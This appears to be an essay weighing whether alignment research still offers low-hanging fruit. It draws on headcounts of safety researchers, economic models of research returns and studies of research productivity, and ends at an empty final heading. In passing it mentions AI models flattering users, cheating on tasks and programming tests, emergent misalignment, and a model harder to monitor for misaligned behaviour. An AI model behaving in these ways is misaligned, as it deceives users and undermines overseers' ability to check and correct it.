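# Is There Still Low-Hanging Fruit in Alignment Research?

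## What counts as low-hanging fruit, and how young is alignment research?

Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems act as their makers and users intend. Developers build a modern AI system by training a neural network on a very large body of text, then adjusting it with examples and rewards, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The network can pick up habits that nobody wanted, including familiar ones such as flattering the user. The field began with the fear that a system would pursue goals of its own and become too capable for anyone to correct. Alignment is part of a wider field, technical AI safety, which also includes work on monitoring and containing systems that may already be misaligned.

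Most of the research, probably more than four fifths, is empirical and consists of experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots. A well-known example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compared the model's answers, a second network learned to predict which answers they would prefer, and OpenAI then tuned the language model to score well with that second network. The raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion, as Ngo (2026), a former OpenAI researcher, recalls in *What just happened?*, a history of the field.

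Theoretical work is mostly mathematics. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define its own truth. This seems to be a problem for a machine that must judge whether to trust its own conclusions or those of an improved copy. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, published in 2013 by Paul Christiano and colleagues, proved that a system that assigns probabilities to sentences can avoid most of this problem, because it can hold beliefs about its own probabilities that are accurate to within any margin, however small. A logic professor told Ngo that the result belongs in every logic textbook.

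### Three conditions

In research, low-hanging fruit is work that takes few resources, is open to people without long training in the field, and produces valuable results. A project can have some of these qualities without the others, though people often use the phrase as if they always occur together.

In a typical small project in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, a student downloads an open model such as Llama and records its internal activity while it cheats on a task and while it does not. Subtracting one average from the other gives a "cheating direction" in the network. The project needs a rented graphics card and a few weeks, and someone who can program can learn the method from tutorials. It is much less clear whether the finding makes any AI system safer. *Mech Interp is a La Croix of Actual Safety Research* (2026) raises this complaint with nearly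 the same example. Its author, an interpretability researcher, left a talk with the policy researcher Stephen Casper half persuaded that such studies are interesting but do little for safety. Other researchers dispute that. If Casper is right, the project is cheap and open but fails the third condition because it does little for safety.

Christiano's theorem fails a different test, because few people without years of experience in logic could have found it, though it took almost nothing but thinking time and may prove valuable. A simple change to the training data for a company's largest model might be valuable and easy to think of, but only a handful of companies could afford to try it.

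The first two conditions are fairly easy to check in advance, by pricing the computing time and looking at who has done similar work. Value is harder to judge, because it often becomes clear only years later and depends on what one thinks alignment research is for.

### The average researcher and the next one

Someone deciding whether to enter the field needs to know how much one more person would add to its output, called the marginal product. This is different from the average output of its current members. If N researchers together produce F(N), the average is F(N)/N and the marginal product is F(N+1) − F(N).

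The average output per researcher can be very different from what one more researcher adds. Suppose 600 researchers produce 300 worthwhile results a year, or half a result each. A 601st joins and publishes a good paper that year, but another group was two months from the same finding. Although the newcomer's output is above average, the field has gained only two months on one result.

The gap can also be in the opposite direction, because a newcomer's work may raise everyone else's output. In 2025, several groups followed up on emergent misalignment, the finding that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, lists 17 pieces of work on it from a single year. Much of the original finding's value lies in those follow-ups, so counting only the discoverers'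 own papers would miss it.

Averages also mislead in research because output is heavy-tailed. A commenter on *How hard a problem is alignment?* points out that a few people account for a large share of publications and citations. The mean is therefore well above what a typical researcher produces, and if a hundred typical researchers left a field of 600, its total output would fall by much less than a sixth. The marginal product of an extra researcher may still be large, but it is hard to observe because measuring it means guessing what would have happened without that person.

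### How many people work on it

The most detailed public headcount is Stephen McAleese's. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) put technical AI safety at about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full-time work. In 2025, McAleese counted about 600, plus another 500 in non-technical work such as policy. An exponential curve fitted to the technical figures from 2010 to 2025 rises by 21% a year, doubling roughly every three and a half years.

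McAleese searched for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and listed 70. He estimated the number of staff at each from its team page, LinkedIn and published output, making what he called an intuitive guess. For earlier years, he assumed that every organisation had been as large as it was in 2025.

That last assumption inflates the counts for the early years. The model lists Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers from 2010, the year it was founded, and OpenAI with its full 2025 headcount from 2016. A commenter who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in the whole field, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that the model's figure was too high. Because the early figures are inflated, the true growth rate is probably above 21%. Going from 30 people in 2015 to 600 in 2025 takes growth of about 35% a year. Another commenter had been surprised that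 alignment seemed to be growing more slowly than AI capabilities research, which the commenter guessed was growing by 30–40% a year, but the corrected figure puts the two at about the same pace.

The total for 2025 may be much too low as well. One reader noticed that each revision had raised the numbers for past years and inferred that the true total was 50–100% higher than the current count, or 900 to 1,200. This is weak evidence, because some of the upward revision came from the change of method. The individual entries are stronger evidence. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley estimated 18 technical FTEs there, where McAleese had 10. The same researcher pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, along with academics who work on safety but don't call it that. Other errors make the total too high. One organisation appeared twice, and about 50 of the FTEs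 belong to organisations that mainly train or house researchers.

The counts differ most for the AI companies. McAleese's list gives Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta a combined 90 FTEs. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* puts more than 500, "in some sense", on what it calls iterative alignment, which means nudging a model's behaviour after its main training. Most of the large companies have teams doing this. Most of the gap comes from how alignment research is defined. These teams make a commercial product follow instructions, and people in the field disagree about whether that is alignment research or ordinary product development.

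Estimates for 2026 are rougher and have the same problem. In March, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) looked at how the AI companies staff their safety work and concluded that the people doing it might fit on one transatlantic flight. In June, *PSA* (Nguyen and Barnett, 2026) went further and argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its list of those who do starts with the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group, and parts of Google DeepMind. A commenter on *PSA* replied that techniques developed on today's models will probably still matter for stronger ones, and so estimated that a few hundred people do "direct alignment work".

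The field has somewhere between a few dozen and well over a thousand members, depending on who is counted. For most purposes a figure in the high hundreds is reasonable, excluding the companies' product teams. The field is also growing. Sequent, a non-profit founded in June 2026 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the start-up Timaeus, hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years, according to its launch post, which the podcast *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* (2026) carried. That would be around a tenth of McAleese's 2025 total. Training fellowships were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, several times the number of technical researchers McAleese counted in 2025.

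### In what sense the field is young

Alignment is not an especially new idea. The oldest organisation on McAleese's list, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), dates from 2000, and by the early 2010s its researchers and a circle of online writers were producing theory like Christiano's. But the field lacked people and money. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, made its first AI safety grant in 2015. Two years later, by Ngo's account, it gave $3.75 million to MIRI, almost $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI. Ngo, who now does theoretical work himself, thinks the money went to the wrong places, but the sums still show how suddenly the field gained funding.

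The field's institutions are younger than that. Of the 70 entries on McAleese's list, 45 have a starting date of 2022 or later. Gleave (2025) recalled in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that the first Alignment Workshop, one of the field's regular meetings, took place a few months after the release of ChatGPT. If the headcount doubled between 2022 and 2025, at least half of the people in the field in 2025 had been there for three years or less. Some of the doubling reflects a more thorough search, so the true share may be a little lower, but a researcher with five years' experience is still highly experienced by the field's standards.

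The objects of study are newer still. A chemist can take up a question about benzene that was left open in 1950, but alignment researchers work on models that companies replace every few months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported concern that the model was harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour than its predecessors. Anyone who studied that problem in December was working on a three-month-old system. Even a field with a long history and plenty of staff can face questions that nobody has tried to answer when the systems it studies are this new. Answers can also go out of date before others have time to build on them.

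Young fields often lack an agreed definition of success, and alignment clearly lacks one. One senior alignment researcher at Anthropic told Ngo that the best way to track the team's progress was to use Claude, the company's model, and see how aligned it was. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly looks at how models behave. It reports that more capable models have also been better aligned by several measures, including how closely they comply with their written specifications, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. By this standard, progress is gradual and visible in the products.

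Sequent's founders instead want "a priori confidence", meaning good grounds to believe that a superintelligent system will be safe before anyone trains it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, quotes their judgement that the companies' empirical programmes are unlikely to provide it. Good behaviour in current models, however consistent, would not meet this standard by itself. One reason is that RLHF relies on people to judge the model's answers, and *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes the usual objection that people will not be able to reliably judge the work of a system much more capable than they are. Ngo's standard is a new scientific theory of intelligent agents, modelled on Newton's mechanics, and he thinks most of the field has stopped trying for one.

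Even writers who try to define the goal end up with conditions that nobody can test yet. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* says that a solution includes being able to get a significant part of the benefits of superintelligence from superintelligent agents. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, from March 2026, estimates that alignment requires more effort than the steam engine and probably less than the Apollo programme, and guesses that 10–20% of the work is done. The author calls this a "guesstimate", and it could hardly be more than that, because the people doing the work disagree about what the other 80–90% consists of. For example, a newcomer who halves the rate at which current models cheat on programming tasks has made obvious progress by the Anthropic researcher's test, but Sequent's founders would first want to know whether the method gives any assurance about a model that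 does not exist yet.

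## What do models of research predict for one more researcher?

Economists who study long-run growth treat research as a kind of production, in which researchers go in and new ideas come out. Their usual equation for this, the idea production function, goes back to Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*:

new ideas per year = δ · L^λ · A^φ

L is the number of researchers and A is the stock of ideas people have already found. δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) describes what happens when more people work at the same time, and φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect the next ones.

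Jones corrected an earlier model by Paul Romer, which in effect set both exponents to 1. In Romer's model, five times as many researchers would make technology grow five times as fast. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the history of these models, quotes the figures Jones used against Romer's model. The number of scientists and engineers in American research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly 1 million in 1987, but income per head grew no faster as a result. Jones kept the form of Romer's equation but let the exponents take other values.

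### Duplication, shoulders and fishing ponds

If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.75, twice as many people produce only 68% more ideas. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call this "stepping on toes". Two people may find the same improvement in inkjet printing without knowing about each other, or several companies may race for the same patent. AI agents can duplicate work too.

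A shortage of talent would also lower λ. *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), an essay reporting on a conference, relays the view that the best researchers are already in their field, so five geniuses and 500,000 competent careerists get no further than five geniuses and five careerists. This is less convincing for a field as small as alignment, where many of the people who would be best at it probably work on something else. William Petty made the opposite point in 1682, writing that an "ingenious curious man" is more likely to turn up among 4 million people than among 400 (quoted in Jones, 2004, *Growth and Ideas*). *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies the same reasoning to alignment and predicts that the most talented member of a larger field will be better.

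Economists do not agree on the value of λ. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) use 1 as their baseline and 0.75 as a check, and they cite earlier work in which λ might exceed 1 because researchers help each other. They also expect more duplication when a workforce doubles within a year than when it grows slowly. The alignment workforce roughly doubled in three years, which puts it between those two cases.

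The other exponent, φ, measures the balance between two opposite effects that can operate at once. Each discovery can make later ones easier, which economists call standing on shoulders, or harder, which is known as fishing out. Jones compares fishing out to a pond stocked with 100 fish, where every catch makes the next fish harder to find. φ is positive when the first effect is stronger and negative when the second is. In alignment, for example, a published method for finding a "cheating direction" inside a language model saves time for the next student who does such a study, but it also means that the simplest study of this kind has already been done.

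### A worked example

Differentiating the equation with respect to L gives the marginal product:

λ · δ · L^(λ−1) · A^φ = λ × (new ideas per year ÷ L)

One more researcher therefore adds λ times the average researcher's output. If λ = 0.75 and researchers average half a worthwhile result each per year, one more adds 0.375 of a result that year. This leaves out the effect on later research. The newcomer's results also become part of A, which helps later researchers if φ is positive and leaves them less to find if φ is negative.

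Now suppose L doubles from 300 to 600, as it did between McAleese's counts for 2022 and 2025. If nothing else changes, the marginal product falls to 2^(−0.25), or 0.84, of its old value. But the stock of ideas will have grown too. If it also doubled, the marginal product is also multiplied by 2^φ. With φ = 0.5, the marginal product is 1.19 times its old value, so a researcher who joins in 2025 adds more than one who joined in 2022, despite the crowding. With φ = −0.5, it is 0.59 times its old value.

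The break-even value of φ is 1 − λ, which is 0.25 in this example. A weak shoulders effect is not enough, because it also has to make up for the duplication.

Nobody has measured φ for alignment, and the values economists use for other fields differ even in sign. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models economy-wide technology with λ = 0.75 and a rate of decline that corresponds to φ = −1.4. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, draws on studies of software such as chess programs and computer vision. Its default values correspond to λ = 0.4 and φ = 0.68, but it measures research input by spending instead of headcount.

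| Case | λ | φ | Marginal product after L and A both double (old value = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, standing on shoulders | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.19 |
| Illustration, no effect of past ideas | 0.75 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Illustration, fishing out | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.59 |
| Software | 0.4 | 0.68 | 1.06 |
| Whole economy | 0.75 | −1.4 | 0.32 |

φ depends on what counts as one unit of progress, so alignment won't necessarily look like the software row, even though it is mostly research on software. The software row measures A as efficiency, meaning how much a program achieves with a given amount of computing. If each doubling of efficiency counts as one step instead, the same numbers imply that a team of fixed size needs about 25% longer for each step than for the one before, which is fishing out. The same ambiguity affects claims that ideas are getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues estimate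 that American research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, but they define productivity in terms of percentage growth, so it falls whenever φ is below 1, even if each researcher is finding more than before.

Alignment has no agreed unit for measuring new knowledge. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) proposes defining one as the amount that halves the risk of losing control over AI. Reducing the risk from 2% to 1% then counts for as much as reducing it from 20% to 10%. The same field could easily seem to be speeding up if researchers count published findings but barely moving if they count halvings of risk.

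If people could agree on a unit for research results, the rest of the measurement would be fairly simple. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that when research effort and its results both grow steadily, the ratio λ/(1 − φ) equals the growth rate of A, the stock of useful results, divided by the growth rate of research effort. By McAleese's counts, the number of alignment researchers has grown 21% a year. With λ = 0.75, φ is positive if the stock has been growing by more than about 15% a year. The marginal product of a researcher rises only if the stock grows faster than the number of researchers, so by more than 21% a year. Headcount is an incomplete measure of effort, because it leaves out the computing power used for experiments and AI assistants. If each researcher has much more computing power than in 2022, some of the extra output comes from that increase.

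### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

The idea production function suits a field that produces many ideas, each somewhat useful. Alignment might be more like a single problem that researchers either solve or fail to solve. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, worked out what to expect from extra research on such a problem when nobody knows how difficult it is.

Suppose that a problem has a difficulty D, which is the amount of work needed to solve it. Less work than D achieves nothing. Before starting, people do not know D even to within a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt makes this more precise by requiring that no tenfold range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years, has more than a 30% chance of containing D. The simplest way to represent such ignorance is to spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, between a lowest plausible difficulty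 x and a highest plausible difficulty y. The chance of having solved the problem after z units of work is then

ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Under this formula, returns are logarithmic: every doubling of the total work adds the same chance of success. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years adds as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, although it takes a hundredth of the work. The chance that the next unit of work brings success is therefore proportional to 1/z, where z is the work done so far.

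People who have done z units of work without success can rule out every difficulty below z. This raises the chance that the next unit succeeds to 1 ÷ (z · ln(y/z)), which falls a little more slowly than 1/z until z gets close to y. Another common way to represent ignorance, the Pareto distribution, gives α/z, where α is a constant. All of these formulas divide by the work done so far.

Applying this to alignment requires an estimate of the total work to date. A field that has reached 600 FTEs after growing steadily by 21% a year has done 600 ÷ ln(1.21), or about 3,150, researcher-years of work. If the growth continues, the total doubles every 3.6 years, and the value of one more researcher-year halves in the same time. With the corrected growth rate of 35%, the field has done about 2,000 researcher-years, and the value halves every 2.3 years. If the field is twice as large as McAleese thought,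 the total is also twice as large, but the halving time stays the same.

Suppose that solving alignment takes between 100 and 1 million researcher-years. After 3,150 researcher-years without success, the next one has about a 1 in 18,000 chance of completing the solution. After 6,300, the chance is about 1 in 32,000. The field's total chance of success stays at 3–4% a year, but it is divided among more and more researchers. The range is made up, and a wider one would make all these chances smaller.

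The philosopher Nicholas Rescher reached a similar conclusion about science in the 1970s. He argued that the number of first-rate results grows only with the logarithm of the resources spent. American research spending grew by about 10% a year after the Second World War, and on Rescher's account this would produce only a steady flow of first-rate results. The historian Derek de Solla Price claimed that half of a field's papers come from a group about as large as the square root of its membership. That group would have about 17 people in a field of 300 and about 24 in a field of 600. A square root flattens out more slowly than a logarithm, but on Price's account too, most of the extra members add little.

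Logarithmic returns also make differences in difficulty less important than they seem. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* considers a problem that has a 10% chance of being solved if the resources for it double. A problem one-tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10% chance. The essay argues that most solvable problems are easier than that. A newcomer can often learn more from how many people already work on a problem than from how hard it looks.

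### One problem or many

Much of the work in alignment looks like a set of separate questions, such as how to detect lying or how to stop a model from cheating on tests, and an answer to one can be useful without the others. Cotton-Barratt extended the argument to fields of this kind. Suppose the problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with about as many between 10 and 100 units of work as between 100 and 1,000. If people start with the easiest problems, each range takes about ten times as much work as the one before and yields about the same benefit. The returns are again logarithmic, but here that describes the benefits actually gained as researchers solve problems, not just the benefits expected in advance.

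Returns are only approximately logarithmic. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, and people work on all the unsolved ones at once. As total work went from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the marginal value fell by a factor of 1.4, rather than the 2 that exactly logarithmic returns would give, because with fewer problems left each one got more attention. With 200 such problems the factor was 1.9. Cotton-Barratt suspected that the slower decline was an artefact of fixing the number of problems, since in real fields more work usually raises more questions. The follow-up work on emergent misalignment fits this suspicion.

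For alignment, a bigger difficulty is that the approximation is least accurate at the beginning and end of a field. If a new field has fifty untouched problems that each take about a month, the fiftieth month of work is worth as much as the first, and returns only begin to fall when those problems run out. A field that keeps getting new systems to study may have a supply of such problems for years. In that case, the 3.6-year halving time is too pessimistic for ordinary, useful results, even if it is reasonable for a complete solution.

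The argument for many problems also assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than all the others, and that hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones. Both assumptions are doubtful in alignment. If one breakthrough matters more than everything else combined, the number of smaller results newcomers can produce is a poor measure of the field's progress, and the version with a single problem is the better guide.

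### Working to a deadline

The argument so far has ignored time, but alignment researchers want a solution before anyone builds an AI system that people cannot control. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) pointed out that with a deadline, the value of one more unit of work is inversely proportional to the total work that people will do before the deadline. The work they have already done matters only as part of that total.

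This changes what the 3.6 years means. If the deadline is fixed, a researcher-year in 2026 and another in 2029 add equally to the same total, so joining early has no special advantage. The value of a researcher-year depends instead on how far away the deadline is. At 21% growth, the field will have done about 4,600 researcher-years two years from now and about 21,000 ten years from now. One more researcher-year is therefore worth about 4.6 times as much if the deadline is two years away as if it is ten years away.

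Since nobody knows the date, this is a reason to give extra weight to the early scenarios. In 2015, researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated that roughly human-level AI was about a fifth as likely to arrive in the next 20 years as in the 50 years after that. Using their median estimates, they still found extra work aimed at the early case to be about three times as valuable as extra work aimed at the later one, mostly because they expected the later case to receive ten times as much work in total.

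The result depends on the assumption that today's work does not affect how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite extreme, in which extra work attracts more work, so that raising the total by 1% now keeps it 1% higher until the deadline. One researcher-year is now about 1/3,150 of the total, but in 3.6 years it will be only 1/6,300. Under this assumption, joining early does make a researcher's work more valuable, and the halving time applies again. With the institute's estimates, work on the later scenario was then about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one. Reality is probably between the two extremes, because a paper that opens up a new line of research attracts some further work, but a small improvement to an existing method usually does not.

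### A problem that changes

Cotton-Barratt's formulas also treat D as fixed, but companies keep replacing the systems that alignment researchers study, so some old work stops being relevant. Suppose that half of all alignment work loses its relevance every two years. Only about 1,100 of the 3,150 researcher-years to date would still count, and the next unit of work would be worth nearly three times as much as the simple sum implied. This would leave more for newcomers to do, but the value of the next unit would still halve every 3.6 years while the field keeps expanding, because the relevant total would grow by 21% a year.

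The new systems may also be harder to make safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) includes a "safety tax" parameter, which is positive when better performance means that a given level of safety takes more work. If it were 0.5, doubling a system's performance would mean that the same amount of work produced 29% less safety. But better systems can also make research easier. Researchers who experiment on them can be more confident that they are studying the right kind of machine, as *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* notes, and can also use them as assistants. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, how much a month of safety work achieves depends directly on how capable AI is at the time.

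Extra resources have a limited effect in that model. In a scenario from a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), multiplying the share of computing power that goes to safety research by 20 raises the rate of learning by a factor of only 2.74. Half of the learning in the scenario does not depend on the safety share, and the other half grows with its square root. The paper presents these numbers as an illustration, so they are not evidence of how fast returns actually diminish. But if progress does depend more on the available models than on the number of researchers, a newcomer might achieve more by working a year later with better tools.

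### Why early work may be worth more

Toby Ord, a philosopher who was also at the Future of Humanity Institute, had a different reason for thinking that much research should wait. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help, a problem Ord called nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that companies have built another kind, or that better tools would have made the work easy. Ord thought specific research done then could have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Surveyed experts at the time gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI.

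Ord thought other kinds of work were worth more if people did them early. Changing a field's direction helps more when the field has further to go, and a skill is more useful to someone with many years left to use it. Recruiting can have the largest effect, since an hour spent on it early might bring in a hundred hours of other people's work later. Some research also has to happen in sequence because each step needs the result of the one before, so adding people at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this last point. He later accepted Cotton-Barratt's argument about uncertain deadlines as a further reason to do some direct research early.

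The balance has shifted since then. Researchers can now test ideas on powerful language models, so nearsightedness is a weaker objection to direct work, and investments that take decades to produce results look riskier. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compared the scenarios again in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) and concluded that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably achieve most if AI research becomes fully automated within two to ten years. People who can start direct work immediately have the most influence at the short end of that range, and funders have the most at the long end, because it takes time to train researchers and build organisations with their money.

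Many newcomers are in neither position, because they need training before they can contribute. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, Ord lists completing a PhD and founding a research field among the things that can become very valuable, but only after some years. Ord put the chance of AI transforming the world within five years at about one in five. By that estimate, someone who started a five-year PhD in 2026 has about a 20% chance of finishing after the transformation. The essay also includes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, with a median date of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. On that forecast, the student would more likely than not finish after such AI had arrived.

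## Is research productivity falling, and does the evidence apply to a young field?

Most claims that research is getting harder go back to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published in 2020. They found that research productivity had fallen in nearly every case they studied. They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. If 100 researchers improve a technology by 5% a year, and it later takes 200 to achieve the same 5%, research productivity has halved.

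They usually had figures for research spending but not for headcount, so they calculated an effective number of researchers by dividing the spending by the average pay of men with a college degree. This also accounts for a shrinking supply of talent, because if an industry has to hire less able people and pays them less, each counts as less than one researcher.

### Chips, crops, drugs and the whole economy

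The clearest case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 41 chip companies and equipment makers. They found that by 2014 the industry needed 18 times as many researchers as in 1971 to keep up the same rate of doubling, so research productivity had fallen by 6.8% a year. The factor ranged from 8 to 26 depending on which spending they included. For Intel alone it was 347, but Intel was a start-up in 1971 with 0.4% of the industry's research spending, so that figure mainly reflects Intel's own growth.

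Crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on better corn seed grew 23-fold from 1969 to 2009 while corn yields grew more slowly than before, so research productivity fell by a factor of 52. But research productivity for cotton rose slightly if we count work on pests and weeds. In medicine, American regulators approved about as many new drugs each year as they had in 1970, although research effort had risen ninefold. Research productivity in medicine had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered, for an overall fall by a factor of 5.

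For the American economy as a whole, the measure of technology is total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain. By this measure, research productivity has halved about every 13 years since the 1930s, for the total fall by a factor of 41 mentioned earlier. Most of that fall comes from research effort, which grew by a factor of 23. Slower economic growth accounts for the rest, a factor of less than 2.

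Research productivity has also fallen across the whole economy, which includes new fields such as gene editing. New fields have therefore not made up for the decline that the case studies found in older ones. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that research opening up new areas could still be as productive as ever if all the additional researchers went into improving existing products. They thought this unlikely, but could not rule it out with their data.

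### Cancer research

One of the cases Bloom and colleagues studied looks more encouraging for a young field. For cancer, they counted publications or clinical trials as the input and years of life saved as the output. Research productivity rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell. In 1985, each published trial corresponded to more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 this had fallen to just over 1. For breast cancer, it fell from about 16 to less than 1. They wrote that, at least in some areas, it "may get easier to find new ideas at first before getting harder".

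This is weak evidence for a general rule. The series begins in 1975 because the survival data do, and cancer research was already an old field by then. The total for all cancers includes breast cancer, so the two cases are not independent. The output figures also depend on five-year survival after diagnosis, which rises when doctors find tumours earlier, even if patients die at the same age as before. In heart disease, the other medical example, years of life saved rose and fell several times but showed no large trend.

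Still, the cancer results depend heavily on the starting date. Measured in publications, research productivity for all cancers rose rapidly between 1975 and 1985, then fell steeply, leaving it lower in 2006 than in 1975 by a factor of only 1.2. A study that began in 1985 would have found a much larger decline.

### The catch in the measure

Research productivity in this sense stays constant only if a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth, so it can fall even if each researcher keeps adding the same absolute amount.

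A new field might have 10 known results and 10 researchers, who each add one result a year. The stock of results would grow by 100% in the first year, 50% in the second, 20% in the fifth and 10% in the tenth. Measured as the growth rate per researcher, research productivity would fall by 90%, even though each researcher still adds one result a year. In an old field that starts with 1,000 results and also adds 10 a year, the growth rate would fall only from 1% to 0.92% over the same period. The measure therefore makes productivity appear to fall fastest in the youngest fields.

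Bloom and colleagues say that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, asked why exponential growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues defend it by arguing that an idea typically raises incomes by a certain percentage, not by a fixed number of dollars. They dropped this benchmark where it made no sense, counting new drugs one by one and treating life expectancy as rising by a steady number of years per decade.

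We can work out how much the catch matters from their figures. Multiplying research productivity by the growth in the level of the technology gives the absolute gain per researcher.

| Case | Effective researchers | Research productivity | Absolute gain per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s to 2000s | up 23-fold | down by a factor of 41 | down by a factor of about 14 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down by a factor of 18 | up about 165,000-fold |
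| Corn seed, 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down by a factor of 52 | down by a factor of about 26 |
| New drugs, 1970–2014 | up 9-fold | down by a factor of 5 | down by a factor of 5 |

The catch reverses the result for chips, but the other three cases still show large declines. Bloom and colleagues also find the weakest diminishing returns in chips. Their estimate corresponds to φ = 0.8 in the idea production function, which means past discoveries made further transistors easier to add. They suggest that research productivity in chips fell so fast mainly because the industry expanded its research so quickly. An extra thousand transistors mattered far more in 1971 than in 2014, so the absolute figure is not the true measure either.

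People can at least argue about which unit is better for chips, but alignment has no agreed unit, so nobody can add it to the table. Part of the Moore's Law calculation could still be used. Bloom and colleagues counted how many people it took to double chip density at different dates. An alignment researcher could similarly record how many months of work it takes to halve the rate at which each new model cheats on programming tasks. Nobody seems to have kept such a record long enough to show a trend.

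### Fewer ideas, or less growth from each idea?

Bloom and colleagues mostly infer the supply of ideas from growth. *Is Our Research Productivity in Decline?* (Shkliarevsky, 2022) summarises complaints by the writer Alexey Guzey, including one about this inference. Guzey argued that total factor productivity does not reliably measure innovation, and that a few selected industries cannot establish a general trend.

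In 2025, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues gave a more detailed reply in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (current version 2026). They linked American patents to Census Bureau records of private employers from 1977 onwards, which let them ask separately whether research spending was producing fewer patents and whether patents were producing less growth.

Fort and colleagues found that patents per dollar of research spending, adjusted for inflation, rose about 1.5-fold. When a firm raised its research spending by 10%, it obtained about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.6% more in the 2010s. The link between patents and growth did not weaken. Firms' average growth did fall after the early 2000s, but for reasons unrelated to their own patents. Fort and colleagues suspect that firms now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because large companies have become better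 at keeping competitors out. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) also used Census data and concluded that ideas are not getting harder to find.

The studies disagree partly because they include different firms. Among companies listed on the stock market, which Bloom and colleagues used for their company data, patents per research dollar were lower at the end of the period than at the start. The increase appears only when private firms are included. Patents are also an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms keep some inventions secret and patent others of little value. Fort and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with citations from other firms and with "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both measures also rose relative to research spending. However, the number of patents granted grew more slowly than research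 spending alone would predict, which gives some support to the view that research productivity is falling.

The study's findings on breakthrough patents are the most relevant to a new field. These patents surged during the personal computer and internet boom of the late 1980s and 1990s, then fell sharply before starting to recover. Fort and colleagues take this as a sign that a new technology can bring a burst of ideas that levels off as the area matures. Language models may have started a similar burst in alignment research. If so, the average decline across a whole economy is not much of a guide to research during the burst, though it may be a reasonable guide to what comes afterwards.

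The distinction between ideas and growth also applies to alignment. A method for detecting deception makes no system safer until a company uses it. If companies adopted few published methods, their models would improve slowly even if good ideas were still easy to find. In that case, more researchers looking for ideas would not help much, and a newcomer might achieve more by making an existing method cheap enough for companies to use.

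### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

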